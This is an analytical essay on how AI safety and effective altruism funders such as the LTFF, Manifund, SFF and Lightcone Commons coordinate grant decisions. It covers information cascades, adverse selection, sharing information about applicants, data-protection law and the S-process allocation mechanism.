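Joel Becker, the Manifund regrantor whose eight grants in 2023 mostly came before anyone else's, paid more attention to what other funders were likely to do. He looked for projects that others might not fund because they were too small, too politically awkward or run by little-known people. Some of the people he wanted to reach had not realised they could ask for money. He avoided ideas so obvious that he strongly expected someone else to fund them if they were any good, such as a career-transition grant for an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist.

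This approach partly protects against adverse selection, because if an obvious project is still looking for money after several months, other funders have probably seen it and declined.

Becker also passed on some projects that excited him, because he thought others could evaluate them more easily. Grantmakers with more expertise funded all of them. This worked because those grantmakers did evaluate them. If they had also left the projects to someone else, nobody would have funded them.

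On four of Becker's eight grants, other regrantors left comments endorsing his reasoning or deferring to it. The several approvals a later donor saw on a project's page might therefore have all rested on one person's assessment.

### Wrong guesses about the LTFF

According to Linch Zhang, an LTFF manager spoke to several donors who were confident the LTFF would fund certain projects and had funded them first because they could pay sooner. The manager looked into the grants, found that the LTFF had already rejected several of the projects, and doubted that some of the others would have met the fund's bar.

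Speed was a sensible reason to step in, since the LTFF took about two months on average to answer. But a donor who paid early because they expected the LTFF to approve a project acted without the investigation that would have made its approval informative. With the hypothetical approval rates used earlier, 64 per cent of the projects a funder approves are good, compared with 8 per cent of those it declines. A donor who mistakes a declined project for one about to be approved therefore greatly overestimates the chance that it is good. Yellow, a commenter who objected to most private sharing of information about applicants, agreed that anyone relying on the LTFF's likely approval ought to check whether it had already declined the project.

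Other funders made the opposite mistake, according to Dawn Drescher, a co-founder of AI Safety Impact Markets, a platform where projects seek money in public. If a project was within the LTFF's remit but the LTFF had not funded it, these funders reasoned that there was "probably something wrong with it" and declined it too. Drescher had heard this secondhand and was building an alternative to private grantmaking, but a busy funder could plausibly reason this way.

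It would have been especially misleading in 2023. EA Funds expected the LTFF to leave about $640,000 a month of worthwhile projects unfunded for lack of money, even after Open Philanthropy's matching. At the fund's 2022 average of about $40,000 a grant, that is around 16 projects a month that its managers thought worth funding. Other projects without an LTFF grant had never applied for one. Drescher pointed out that some applicants would benefit if the LTFF published its reasons for rejecting them, such as those it declined only because it couldn't find an expert to assess their work.

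### How an information cascade forms

Funders can also make the same mistake even when each of them reasons correctly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes an informational cascade as a situation in which people who have seen others' choices do best to copy them, regardless of their own information.

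Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or weak. Funders examine it one after another, and each forms a favourable or unfavourable impression that is right two times in three. Each funder can see the earlier decisions but not the impressions behind them. A funder pays if it judges the project more likely to be good than weak, and follows its own impression if the chances are even.

1. The first funder has an unfavourable impression. The chance that the project is good falls from one half to one third, so the funder declines.
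2. The second funder infers the first one's impression from the decline. A favourable impression of its own would cancel that out, and it would pay. But its impression is also unfavourable, so the chance falls to one fifth and it declines.
3. The third funder has a favourable impression. This cancels out only one of the two unfavourable ones, which leaves the chance at one third, so the funder declines despite liking the project.
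4. The fourth funder learns nothing from the third one's decline, because the third would have declined whatever its impression was. The fourth is in the same position and declines too, as does everyone after it.

A good project makes an unfavourable impression on both of the first two funders one time in nine (1/3 × 1/3). It then stays unfunded even if the next ten funders all like it. If funders could see one another's impressions, the fourth would know that the third had liked the project. If the fourth liked it too, the count would be two against two, and the fourth would fund it.

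*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews three decades of work on such models. In the basic version, people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced. The review's formula implies that if each impression is right 67 per cent of the time, cascades settle on the right choice 71 per cent of the time. Seeing many earlier decisions is therefore barely better than judging alone, whereas seeing all the earlier impressions would eventually make people almost certain to choose correctly.

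They also cite evidence of similar behaviour outside the laboratory. Patients have refused good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them, and employers treat long unemployment as a sign that other employers have turned the applicant down.

A cascade of declines benefits funders by keeping money from some weak projects. Weak projects make two unfavourable impressions in a row 44 per cent of the time, and the cascade then leaves them unfunded. The same happens to 11 per cent of good projects. If ten funders each followed only their own impression, practically every good project would get money, but so would 98 per cent of the weak ones.

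How soon a cascade starts depends on how much a good project is worth relative to its cost. With the invented approval rates of 70 and 10 per cent, a project that one funder has declined and the next one likes has a 37 per cent chance of being good. That chance falls to 16 per cent after two declines and 6 per cent after three. If a good project is worth twice its cost, a funder needs at least a 50 per cent chance that the project is good, so one decline is enough to deter every later funder. If a good project is worth four times its cost, it takes two declines, and if it is worth ten times its cost, it takes three. Funders who hope for rare, huge successes should therefore be slower to copy a refusal.

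### Breaking a cascade

Cascades are fragile because they rest on little evidence. In the example, every funder from the third onwards is relying on two impressions. One new piece of public evidence in the project's favour would let the next funder's own impression affect its decision again. An applicant who has been declined twice could provide that evidence with a promising early result or a reference from a respected scientist.

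When people know that the first person to decide is even slightly better informed than they are, the second defers at once, and the cascade is based on one person's impression. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, which kept junior judges from following their elders. When applicants approach Coefficient Giving before any small fund, the larger funder decides first.

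Zhang gave the risk of cascades as one reason the LTFF did not publish its rejections. In the model, cascades arise when funders see earlier decisions without the evidence behind them, so publishing only a list of rejected projects would be worse than explaining each rejection in full. An explanation helps only if later funders weigh its evidence instead of just counting the rejection. Zhang's practice of asking Open Philanthropy's staff what they knew about a biosecurity project also avoids the problem, because it seeks their evidence and not just their decision.

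In practice, people copy less than the model predicts. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should*, combined data from 13 experiments and found that the average participant went against their own information only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. The third funder in the example faces odds of exactly 2 to 1, so the average participant in that position would be close to backing the project. Participants lost money by being this stubborn, but their choices revealed what they thought, which helps those who decide later. Grantmakers may be less stubborn than participants, because a bad grant can be embarrassing and few people hear about a good project that went unfunded.

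### When deferring makes sense

The commenter Michael Dickens advised deferring more to evaluators who investigate for themselves, and suggested checking more for oneself in fields where most people defer. He thought that effective altruist grantmakers might mostly investigate for themselves. His impression was that most venture capital investors defer, and don't want to fund a start-up until someone else has.

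When two funders decline the same project, the second decline matters less the more often the second funder copies the first. The invented approval rates illustrate the size of this effect.

| How often the second funder copies the first | Chance the project is good after both decline |
|---|---|
| Never | 2.7% |
| Half the time | 5.4% |
| 90% of the time | 7.3% |
| Always | 7.7% |

Dickens supposed that in some equilibrium everyone defers for a certain share of their decision-making and investigates for the rest, and that a newcomer should use the same mix. That would suit funders with similar knowledge. A funder that knows less than others about a field should defer more there, as Zhang did with biosecurity, and one that knows more should defer less.

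Another commenter, Niki Kotsenko, thought Dickens's rule sounded like an application of a 1980 paper by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, who argued that market prices can't reflect everything informed traders know. If they did, anyone could learn it for free by looking at the price, and traders who had paid for research would earn nothing from it. Those traders would stop doing research, and prices would stop being informative. Prices therefore have to leave out enough of what informed traders know for research to be worthwhile.

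A funder can investigate an applicant or copy other funders' decisions, much as a trader can research an asset or rely on its price. Copying takes little work and is fairly safe when all the other funders investigate carefully, but if they are all copying too, their decisions contain little information and a funder that investigates can find good projects they have missed. A trader who does research can profit from it before the price adjusts, whereas a funder that investigates and declines does all the work while others who hear of the decision benefit. Funders who care only about their own grants will therefore investigate too little.

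### Waiting to be last

A funder could defer even more by waiting until all the others have decided. It would then see their decisions and never pay for a project that someone else would have covered. Its money would seem to go further, but it would be choosing only from projects the others had left.

The LTFF began with a version of this idea. Its early manager, Nick Beckstead, also worked at Open Philanthropy, so he could know why it had not funded a project, and neither funder had to guess what the other would do. He explained in *EA Funds*, an update from the Centre for Effective Altruism, that the original plan was for him to use the fund for grants he wanted to make but couldn't make at Open Philanthropy. He found fewer such grants than the plan had assumed.

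Separate funders can reach a standoff when each waits for the other to give. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob plans to give, she can leave the charity to him and spend her money elsewhere, and Bob can do the same to her. Each therefore has a reason to hide their plans and wait. GiveWell preferred that they be honest and pay half each.

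GiveWell faced this problem with Good Ventures in 2014. Good Ventures announced its grants first, instead of waiting until the end of the year and then topping up each recommended charity to its exact target. It did so because waiting would have cancelled out individual donors' choices between the charities and encouraged them to try to outwait Good Ventures.

The risk that nobody funds a worthwhile project grows with the number of funders who could. Suppose several funders each value a project at four times its cost, any one of them could pay for it, and they decide simultaneously without talking. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. A funder that pays gains three times the cost, while one that holds back gains four times the cost if someone else pays and nothing otherwise. Holding back is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that someone else will pay is at least 75 per cent.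 If all the funders behave alike and are indifferent between paying and holding back, two funders will both hold back about 6 per cent of the time. Five funders will all hold back about 18 per cent of the time, because each has more others to rely on.

When funders wait for each other to give, applicants can lose time and money. *Foundations, stop playing the reckless game of Funding-Chicken* (2020), a post on Nonprofit AF, a blog about charity work, complains that organisations waste time waiting for one foundation to commit so that they can use its support to persuade others. In effective altruism, a person who had worked with several organisations recalled perhaps two cases in which funders all wanted a project to be fully funded but held back some or all of the money because they expected someone else to provide it. In those cases, the project ended up short of money and the organisation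 had to ask again.

In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (March 2026), Zach Stein-Perlman called the strategy "generally uncooperative and bad". The essay also advises funders not to give people a reason to hold back opportunities until they are urgent. Stein-Perlman did not know how funders should share costs in general, and warned that many of the essay's points came from reasoning rather than experience. But the essay notes that funders have different niches, so it is often clear who should pay. In those cases there is no standoff, because everyone knows which funder cannot expect the others to step in.

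A funder can also openly choose to decide last, as Coefficient Giving did in its AI governance call when it told small projects they could apply if other funders had rejected them. This works as long as small funders are willing to decide first. If a small fund also turned governance applicants away until Coefficient Giving had rejected them, those applicants could not apply to either funder first.

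Becker occasionally made a small, early grant to break this kind of deadlock. He meant it as a sign of interest, not an endorsement. Other funders could then see that someone was willing to go first, but they still had to judge the project for themselves.

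## What funders tell one another about applicants

A funder that wants to know why another one declined a project usually has to ask. Linch Zhang describes a case in which someone flagged an LTFF application because a different grantmaker had already rejected it. Zhang asked that grantmaker for help and heard about serious problems with the project lead's professional competence, which mattered because the field was sensitive. A written proposal would probably not reveal such problems. If nobody had noticed the earlier rejection, Zhang would have had no particular reason to ask.

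### Exchanges since 2020

In the Long-Term Future Fund's question session in December 2020, Adam Gleave, one of its managers, explained that the fund sometimes forwarded applications to other funders with the applicant's permission, but had no systematic programme for this. He had thought about copying the "demo days" at which start-ups present to investors, but wasn't sure there were enough funders to make it worthwhile. Oliver Habryka added that the fund's light evaluations worked for established organisations if the managers could talk to other people who were already evaluating those organisations.

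According to *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds*, a guide for applicants, Open Philanthropy also referred some applications to EA Funds, and applicants could say they wanted this. In at least one case, Open Philanthropy and the LTFF's sister fund for effective altruism infrastructure approved the same applicant and then agreed on who would pay for what. If an applicant wanted no public report of their grant and EA Funds was uncomfortable paying for the project privately, it might ask to forward the application to private donors or other large funders.

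A funder can forward an application without sharing an opinion of it. If the first funder liked a project but couldn't pay for it, the forwarded application is a good sign. But the second funder learns nothing from this kind of forwarding about the applicants the first declined on the merits, who are the ones who cause adverse selection.

Caleb Parikh wrote in reply to Zhang's post that by August 2023 the LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had been consulting each other "semi-systematically" for about a year. He did not name the team. He thought data protection and the sensitivity of the information still made this hard for most applications.

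A few weeks later, in the question session run by Linch and colleagues, Parikh said that having a chair who worked at Open Philanthropy had helped less than people might expect. He thought Open Philanthropy didn't want to commit to evaluating applications that the LTFF liked but couldn't afford. He was working on a more systematic way to share applications, which would let Open Philanthropy look at some of them without obliging it to or giving the public the impression that it was obliged. Under such an arrangement, Open Philanthropy could receive an application and never read it, and a third funder might mistake the lack of a grant for a decline.

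Austin Chen estimated in August 2023 that Manifund had consulted the LTFF or Lightspeed Grants on only 2 of its first 20 or so grants, mostly because it didn't want to bother them. Zhang's examples persuaded him to consult other funders a bit more often, though he doubted that Manifund should spend significant resources on the problem.

Funders still seem to share their views of applicants mostly in private conversation. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026), which introduces a public platform for funding AI safety projects, says that what experienced grantmakers really think stays in these conversations and never reaches new funders. It promotes an alternative, but Chen's account of Manifund's first months fits its description. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026), another new platform, makes the exchange more systematic by letting participating funders read every application, including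 some imported from the LTFF, and almost all the evaluations before they commit any money. Evaluators can restrict a write-up to particular readers, and Habryka expects more of them to do so if the number of funders grows.

### What application forms allow

Applicants to several funders agree to some sharing of their applications when they apply. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF org funding application for 2021-H2* warned that SFF might show applications to other funders. SFF's 2026 rules similarly allow it to share an application with funders who might want to support the work, or to evaluate it in retrospect while making other decisions. SFF promises not to share the materials or its own evaluations any further without permission.

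The *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, a form the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has since replaced, let charities permit some disclosures and refuse others. Charities had to let SFF's advisers share the full application with reviewers and other interested funders, but they could choose whether reviewers might disclose four further things: the fact that they had applied, the basic request, the reviewers' scores and the reviewers' written comments. SFF told applicants on the form that some reviewers might look more favourably on those who allowed more disclosure, because it made outside fact-checking easier, while others might sympathise with those who allowed less.

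Coefficient Giving let applicants to its AI governance call decide whether it could show their materials to other potential funders. In an earlier version of the call, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, told applicants that they were "substantially more likely to be funded" if they agreed to sharing. It expected the other philanthropists it advised to give more than $50 million to such work in 2024. The Meta Charity Funding Circle, a group of donors outside AI safety proper, requires applicants to answer a similar yes-or-no question.

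Apart from SFF's optional permissions, these clauses mostly concern what applicants wrote about themselves. They don't clearly cover a grantmaker telling a colleague at another funder that an applicant is unreliable.

### Why the LTFF did not publish its rejections

A public list of rejections, with reasons, would spare funders the trouble of asking. Zhang gave five reasons why the LTFF did not usually publish one:

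- An assessment may include private information that the fund cannot share with other funders.
- Writing up the reasons can take a lot of time, be politically unwise and provoke anger at the fund for "punching down".
- The fund's choices are highly subjective, and publishing them could give them too much authority and start information cascades.
- Other funders often don't think to ask whether the LTFF has rejected a project, and applicants don't always mention it.
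- Sharing negative information would make applying more costly and could put off promising applicants.

The fourth reason for silence is odd, because a public list would help the funders who don't think to ask. Dawn Drescher, who was building a public funding platform, disputed the fifth. Most people Drescher had talked to did not see public criticism as a drawback, because they wanted feedback to improve their plans and funders rarely gave them any. Once they revised a plan, the criticism would reflect badly only on the old draft. But people who discuss their plans with the founder of a public platform are probably more comfortable with publicity than most applicants.

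None of the five reasons prevents a funder from publishing totals. The LTFF could have reported how many applications it declined because of cost, lack of expertise, poor past results or concerns about the applicant, without naming anyone. Other funders could then have better judged the likely reason for an unexplained LTFF decline.

### A private channel and the cost of checking

Scott Alexander, the blogger behind ACX Grants, asked why grantmakers couldn't have a private Slack channel where a funder evaluating an applicant could ask anyone with thoughts on that person to message them privately. Zhang replied that the LTFF was working on something like this but still had some legal and logistical details to settle. Zhang thought the channel could include the LTFF and its sister fund, Open Philanthropy's longtermist teams, Lightspeed, Manifund and perhaps a few European groups, but could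 not systematically include academic funders, government bodies or individual rich donors. No public record appears to show whether the channel ever opened.

Chen thought checking with other funders was worthwhile only for grants above about $50,000, because each check takes grantmakers' time and delays the applicant's answer. A funder that works in rounds can send its peers one list of 40 names and ask for any red flags, but a fund that accepts applications all year interrupts them with every enquiry. The wait also depends on whoever replies last, who may be ill or on holiday. Chen suggested a deadline, such as approving the grant after 48 hours unless someone objects. If each funder had an 80 per cent chance of replying by then, three funders would all reply about half the time, and six only about a quarter of the time.

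The effect of checking with other funders depends on how many applicants they have declined. With the invented approval rates, a fund that receives 100 applications, 10 of them declined elsewhere, wants to make about 21 grants. If it checks all 21 and drops every project with an earlier decline, on average it avoids about one weak grant and loses half a good one. If half its applicants were declined elsewhere, 18 checks would avoid between four and five weak grants and lose between two and three good ones. The tradeoff improves if the other funder explains its decision, because the fund can then keep projects that were declined for reasons it disagrees with.

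Chen's threshold would exempt most small funders' grants. The LTFF's mean grant was about $35,000 in its busiest year, and most of Manifund's grants in 2025 were for $10,000 or less. The exemption is defensible on the first set of figures, but it is harder to defend for a small grant in a sensitive field, where the possible harm depends little on the grant's size.

### Asking applicants directly

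Another commenter, Tristan Williams, proposed that funders include a standard question on application forms about whether other grantmakers had rejected the project or something close to it, and if so, which ones. This would take little time, and the next funder could then contact the earlier one if that seemed worthwhile. Williams acknowledged that the proposal relied on honesty but thought the community was trusting enough for it to work. A commenter called zchuang replied that the LTFF already asked applicants on its form whether they had sought or received money from Open Philanthropy, and that hiding an application wasn't worth the risk in such a small community.

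Zhang agreed that a more standardised question with a set list of funders would be good, but thought the list would be hard to choose. A rejection by the US National Science Foundation isn't very relevant to the LTFF, whereas one by Lightspeed might be.

SFF's old form required charities to name any source, not just those on a fixed list, that had declined to fund the same or similar activities, and to guess why. An optional question covered earlier supporters who had stopped or reduced their funding, whom a question about rejections alone would miss. A former funder often knows more about an organisation than one that has only read its application.

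Funders seldom tell applicants why they were rejected, so applicants have to guess. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) gives no feedback to applicants it doesn't recommend, and Coefficient Giving planned to give none on most first-stage proposals to its governance call. The date of a rejection can help when no reason is given. On 16 October 2024, Open Philanthropy announced that, because so many people had applied to that call, it would reject some proposals it would previously have taken further. A rejection in November 2024 is therefore weaker evidence against a project than one from that summer.

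The question would be useful even if some applicants lied. Suppose other funders have declined 10 of a fund's 100 applicants, and eight of those 10 admit it. Of the 92 who report no decline, only two, or about 2 per cent, are hiding one. If other funders had declined 50 of the 100 and the same proportion admitted it, 10 of the 60 who reported no decline, or about 17 per cent, would be hiding one, so the fund would still have some reason to check.

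### Zhang's rules for sharing

Two days after publishing the post, Zhang set out what one funder should and should not tell another. The table gives an example for each rule, some of them Zhang's and the others hypothetical.

| Information | Pass it on? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal fell below the first funder's bar | No | A literature survey looked useful but not worth $40,000 |
| Poor results from an earlier grant, if the work is public and the second funder knows the field | No | An AI safety funder can read a published AI safety paper for itself |
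| Anything the first funder learned in confidence | No | An applicant dropped a project after a family tragedy |
| The fact of an earlier grant, unless the first funder promised anonymity | Yes | The second funder overlooked a publicly listed grant |
| A judgement of earlier work that is not public | Yes | Only the first funder has read the applicant's report |
| What others said about the applicant's character, if they agree to its being passed on | Yes | A former client describes a broken contract |
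| The first funder's own conclusion about character, if they don't agree | Yes | "We looked into this person and would not fund them" |
| An outside expert's view, in a field the second funder doesn't know | Yes | An approach to asteroid risk that the applicant calls novel is standard in the field |

Most of these rules follow from the idea that funders should share what the others could not easily find out and leave them to judge the rest, so that their errors stay somewhat independent. The rule about conclusions about an applicant's character is an exception. It lets a funder pass on a verdict without the evidence behind it, which is how information cascades start.

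The rules would also leave many declines hidden. The LTFF usually rejected a project because the expected results did not justify the cost, and Zhang would not pass that on. A second funder would have to learn of these declines from applicants, so the rules work best if the application form also asks about them.

A commenter called Tiresias drew the line differently, and would share a poor performance on an earlier grant if the funder had evaluated it directly, but not a negative opinion from someone in a related field, since other funders could find their own experts. Zhang doubted that other funders would do so. Grantmakers have little time and limited ability to investigate, especially outside their own fields, and can easily miss something that any specialist would know. For instance, when an applicant has several papers in a discipline's top journals, outsiders may not realise that the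 discipline's journals are easy to get into and its best work appears elsewhere. Zhang would not be too surprised to have made this kind of mistake in some past grants.

### The fairness objection

Yellow, the commenter who objected to most private sharing, found Zhang's reasons against publishing rejections sensible but thought they counted equally against private channels. Yellow argued that if information is too private to publish, or if publishing it would mean punching down, it is rarely suitable for sharing among an inner circle of funders. Subjective judgements come to be accepted as fact more easily in private, where nobody outside can challenge them. Applicants who fear that a funder will spread negative information about them have more to fear if they can't see it happening. Yellow suspected that it might be fine to let minor criticisms disappear when nobody bothers to tell the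 applicant, as happens now.

Yellow then went through Zhang's examples and concluded that in most of them a funder should either make a public statement or drop the matter:

- Funders should make their own judgements about the quality of a proposal, and not inherit the opinion of one scientist or, worse, one grantmaker's acquaintance.
- If a large grant achieves nothing, the grantmaker should acknowledge that publicly as a fact about its own record. Someone who fails once with a small grant should be free to try again elsewhere, as in other professions.
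- Proven plagiarism or faked data calls for a public statement. Vaguer doubts about character might justify a private word, but if nobody has verified them, other funders should again decide for themselves.

Yellow did allow private warnings about people who repeatedly failed to deliver. Another commenter, weeatquince, made a narrower objection and was uncomfortable with grantmakers telling each other things they wouldn't also tell the applicant.

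In reply, Zhang set a much higher bar for sharing doubts about competence than for sharing concerns about character. But in Zhang's view, the academic who had presented a common line of research as new raised a concern about character, because the application had misdescribed the work. Two other cases were borderline, and Zhang said the anonymised accounts left out details a reader would need to classify them. This answers part of Yellow's complaint about subjective judgements, but it doesn't help a misjudged applicant, who still wouldn't know what the funders had discussed.

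Zhang thanked weeatquince for the feedback and did not dispute it. Zhang had once written fairly detailed comments for a rejected applicant, but someone dissuaded Zhang from sending them, which Zhang thought was probably right. Zhang would have loved the LTFF to give more feedback if it had about three times the grantmaking capacity, but at its existing capacity ranked feedback below tasks such as faster decisions and more careful evaluation. Lack of time is a weaker excuse when a grantmaker has already written the criticism for another funder, because they could send the applicant much the same message.

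Chen proposed a channel where only grantmakers could post but anyone could read. He said he would be happy 97 per cent of the time for the applicant and everyone else to see his thoughts. Manifund already worked a little like this. Joel Becker, one of its regrantors, recalls in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* that he left critical comments on the site and encouraged criticism of his own reasoning. Drescher also preferred to make information public by default, because people who know an applicant well can then correct a false rumour. But the remaining 3 per cent of Chen's thoughts may include the warnings other funders most need.

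Zhang's own experience gives some support to Yellow's worry about unverified judgements. If Zhang had shared the worries about one applicant, which later proved unfounded, the funder that paid for the project might have refused it. With the invented figures, a second funder that accepted the first one's opinion would miss about 4 good projects it would have supported on its own judgement, but would also avoid about 7 weak ones.

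### Data protection and defamation

In Britain and the EU, the law already gives applicants some of what Yellow and weeatquince wanted. That law applied to the LTFF because one of the two charities that housed the fund in 2023 was British. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it cover recorded information about identifiable living people, including opinions about them. They therefore cover a note that an organisation's director is unreliable, but not one about its budget.

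A funder needs a lawful basis to share such a note. Consent is one, but it must be freely given, and a box that applicants must tick to be considered may not qualify. The more likely basis is "legitimate interests", which requires the sharing to be necessary for a genuine purpose that the applicant's interests and rights do not override. Stricter conditions apply to information about health and to allegations of crime. A British or European funder that sends personal data to an American one must usually also use safeguards, such as approved contract terms.

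Under Article 14 of the GDPR, a funder that receives personal data from someone other than the applicant must normally tell the applicant within a month what kind of data it has and where it came from. Article 15 lets applicants ask for a copy of the data, and they can have factual errors corrected. There are exceptions, for example where disclosure would infringe another person's rights. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 also exempts confidential references given for purposes such as employment, training or voluntary work. That exemption doesn't mention grants, so funders can't safely assume their remarks about an applicant will stay private.

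Defamation law differs between EU countries. In England and Wales, telling one other person is enough for a claim, but under the Defamation Act 2013 the statement must have caused, or be likely to cause, serious harm to the person's reputation. Truth is a defence, and so is honest opinion if the statement indicates the facts behind it. The courts also protect statements made without malice between people who share a legitimate interest in the subject, as two funders considering the same applicant probably do. That protection weakens as the audience grows beyond those who need to know. Chen's open channel would let applicants see and answer criticism, but posting there would carry more legal risk for grantmakers than messaging one funder privately.

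## Shared application pools and public reviews

When several funders read the same application at the same time, no funder sees it only after the others have rejected it. Oliver Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, launched Lightcone Commons, a platform for this, in the summer of 2026. Some other platforms publish applications so that any donor can read them.

Lightcone Commons is partly a response to funders who wait for someone else to pay. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* (2026) contrasts donors, who would rather go last, with investors, who want to back a great company first because early money buys the most equity.

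### One application

The form has four required parts: what the applicants are working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and logistical details. None of these headings covers earlier rejections, so funders may not learn of one unless the applicant or an evaluator mentions it.

Applications also arrive by other routes. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* says that anyone who applies to that fund, which Ought sponsors, also enters the general round. Evaluators can recommend projects that never applied. Habryka also imported recent live applications from Manifund, grantmaking.ai and the LTFF, which was closing. Caleb Parikh, the LTFF's departing lead, said almost all of its applications were transferred if the applicants had agreed to sharing. These applicants were still waiting for an answer, so an LTFF application's presence in the pool did not mean the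 fund had declined it.

Funders, evaluators and people with budgets for quick grants can all read an application to Lightcone Commons. According to the application page, they may show it to outside referees and may say publicly that someone applied. Applicants with very sensitive information can leave it out and ask evaluators to contact them for it.

Evaluators may also publish their rankings, including how much of each recommendation the round funded. A ranking could show that an evaluator wanted $100,000 for a project and the round provided nothing, which would help the project with its next funder. But if a project is missing from the ranking, outsiders can't tell whether the evaluator disliked it or never read it.

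### How the S-process divides the money

Lightcone Commons uses a version of the S-process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) developed with Habryka's team and others. The "S" stands for "simulation", because evaluators and funders can try out many ways of delegating decisions before choosing one. Each evaluator specifies how valuable additional money would be to each project. An algorithm then goes through the evaluators in turn, assigning money to whatever each one values most at that point (SFF, 2023).

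On Lightcone Commons, an evaluator ranks projects and states how much each should get before money goes to the next one. Funders can rank projects themselves, or rank evaluators and let those evaluators choose. Funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their budgets.

Suppose a funder called North has $300,000 and one called South has $100,000. North follows an evaluator named Rosa, and South follows one named Tom. They are considering a course, a dataset and a workshop.

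1. Rosa wants up to $120,000 for the course, then up to $200,000 for the dataset. Tom wants up to $80,000 for the course, then up to $100,000 for the workshop.
2. Both want the course to get at least $80,000. Their budgets are in a ratio of 3 to 1, so North pays $60,000 of this and South pays $20,000.
3. Only Rosa wants the course to get another $40,000, so North pays all of it.
4. North's remaining $200,000 goes to the dataset, and South's remaining $80,000 goes to the workshop.

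| Project | North pays (Rosa's choices) | South pays (Tom's choices) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | $100,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| Dataset | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Workshop | $0 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Total | $300,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |

If South had waited for North to pay for the whole course, it could have spent its full $100,000 on the workshop. The platform's closing procedure prevents this. When one funder changes its plans, all the others may change theirs, and the round ends only when every funder approves the result. Funders then have two months to pay, and the platform bars any funder that misses this deadline from future rounds.

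Tom could still save South $20,000 by leaving the course out of his ranking and relying on Rosa to support it. Zvi Mowshowitz writes about AI, has taken part in four SFF rounds and was an evaluator in Lightcone Commons' first round. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), he accepts that people can game the system somewhat, but thinks it would be obvious if they did. By default, everyone on the platform can see the rankings, so Rosa might notice if Tom praised the course in discussion and then left it out.

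Now suppose Rosa hears something worrying about the course's organiser and drops the course. Unless Tom changes his ranking, South's share of the course rises from $20,000 to $80,000. Under this rule, a funder pays most towards the projects that other funders don't want.

The invented approval rates used earlier (70 per cent of good projects and 10 per cent of weak ones) show roughly how much this matters. Suppose two evaluators with equal budgets independently judge 100 equally expensive projects, 20 of them good. Each approves 22. They split the cost of the roughly 11 projects they both approve, of which 92 per cent are good. Each pays in full for about 11 others that the other evaluator rejected, of which only 37 per cent are good. About two-thirds of each evaluator's money therefore goes to projects the other rejected.

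The 37 per cent is the same as for a funder choosing from another funder's declined applications, so reading applications together does not by itself improve these choices. But it lets each evaluator learn of the disagreement and ask about the reasons before any money goes out.

### The first round

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million, with similar rounds every three months. *Lightcone Commons* gives a tentative list of funders.

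| Funder | Planned contribution |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others gave $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5 million |
| First anonymous donor | at least $3 million |
| Second anonymous donor | at least $2 million |
| LTFF | about $2 million |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which Parikh manages | about $2 million |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | about $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | about $100,000 |

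Applications closed on 23 August 2026, and recommendations were due around 23 October. By mid-November the platform had decided the grants and published a report on what it funded.

Coefficient Giving is not on the list, although its main backer, Moskovitz, is. The pool prevents its members from receiving one another's rejected applicants, but they can all still receive applicants Coefficient Giving has declined, who could make up a large share of the pool's applicants.

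The list adds up to about $24 million, more than 60 per cent of it from Tallinn and Moskovitz. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the wealth of both men depends heavily on the value of AI companies. If so, a crash could reduce both contributions at once. Tallinn's condition adds to the risk, because without Moskovitz the other funders on the list would have provided a little over $9 million, slightly less than the $10 million he required. A project that the pool rejected after such a crash might have been good enough for the first round.

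### Applications that evaluators skip

Mowshowitz's account of SFF's 2026 round shows how little time evaluators may have. Even after a preliminary filter, they had more than 200 applications. SFF expected each evaluator to spend about 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spent more than that, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time. He thought the process was "clearly breaking down", though he said that the opportunities were much better than before and that new AI tools helped.

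Lightcone Commons tries to solve this by letting evaluators skip applications. A screening team reads every application first, and evaluators can keep to fields they know. Mowshowitz planned to skip most projects outside his main interests. This should improve the judgements evaluators make, but it also makes it harder to interpret the lack of a review.

At the invented rates, a project that Rosa approves has a 64 per cent chance of being good. If Tom has read it and decided against it, the chance falls to 37 per cent. If he reads only half the applications, chosen without regard to quality, and nobody knows which half, the lack of an approval from him lowers the chance only to 54 per cent. If evaluators listed the applications they had read, funders would know which of these figures to use.

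Funders depend heavily on the evaluators they choose. Habryka suggests that funders who know none of the evaluators spend about 10 hours reading their work and watching their debates, compared with about 50 hours for funders who want to choose projects directly. Ten hours is enough to form a view of an evaluator's reasoning but not to check many of their recommendations. If five funders follow the same evaluator, all five repeat that evaluator's mistakes.

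Seven evaluators had agreed to take part in the first round when Habryka announced it. Two of them, Habryka and Parikh, had managed the LTFF together. Another two, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. People who work closely together are likely to share some errors, so seven favourable opinions could be weaker evidence than seven independent ones. Funders can reduce this problem by bringing their own evaluators.

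Evaluators receive 2 per cent of the money that funders direct through them. This rewards them for earning funders' trust, which they may do by explaining themselves well and arguing openly with colleagues. But the fee does not depend on how the projects turn out. An evaluator who thought a round had few good projects would lose income by advising funders to hold back their money.

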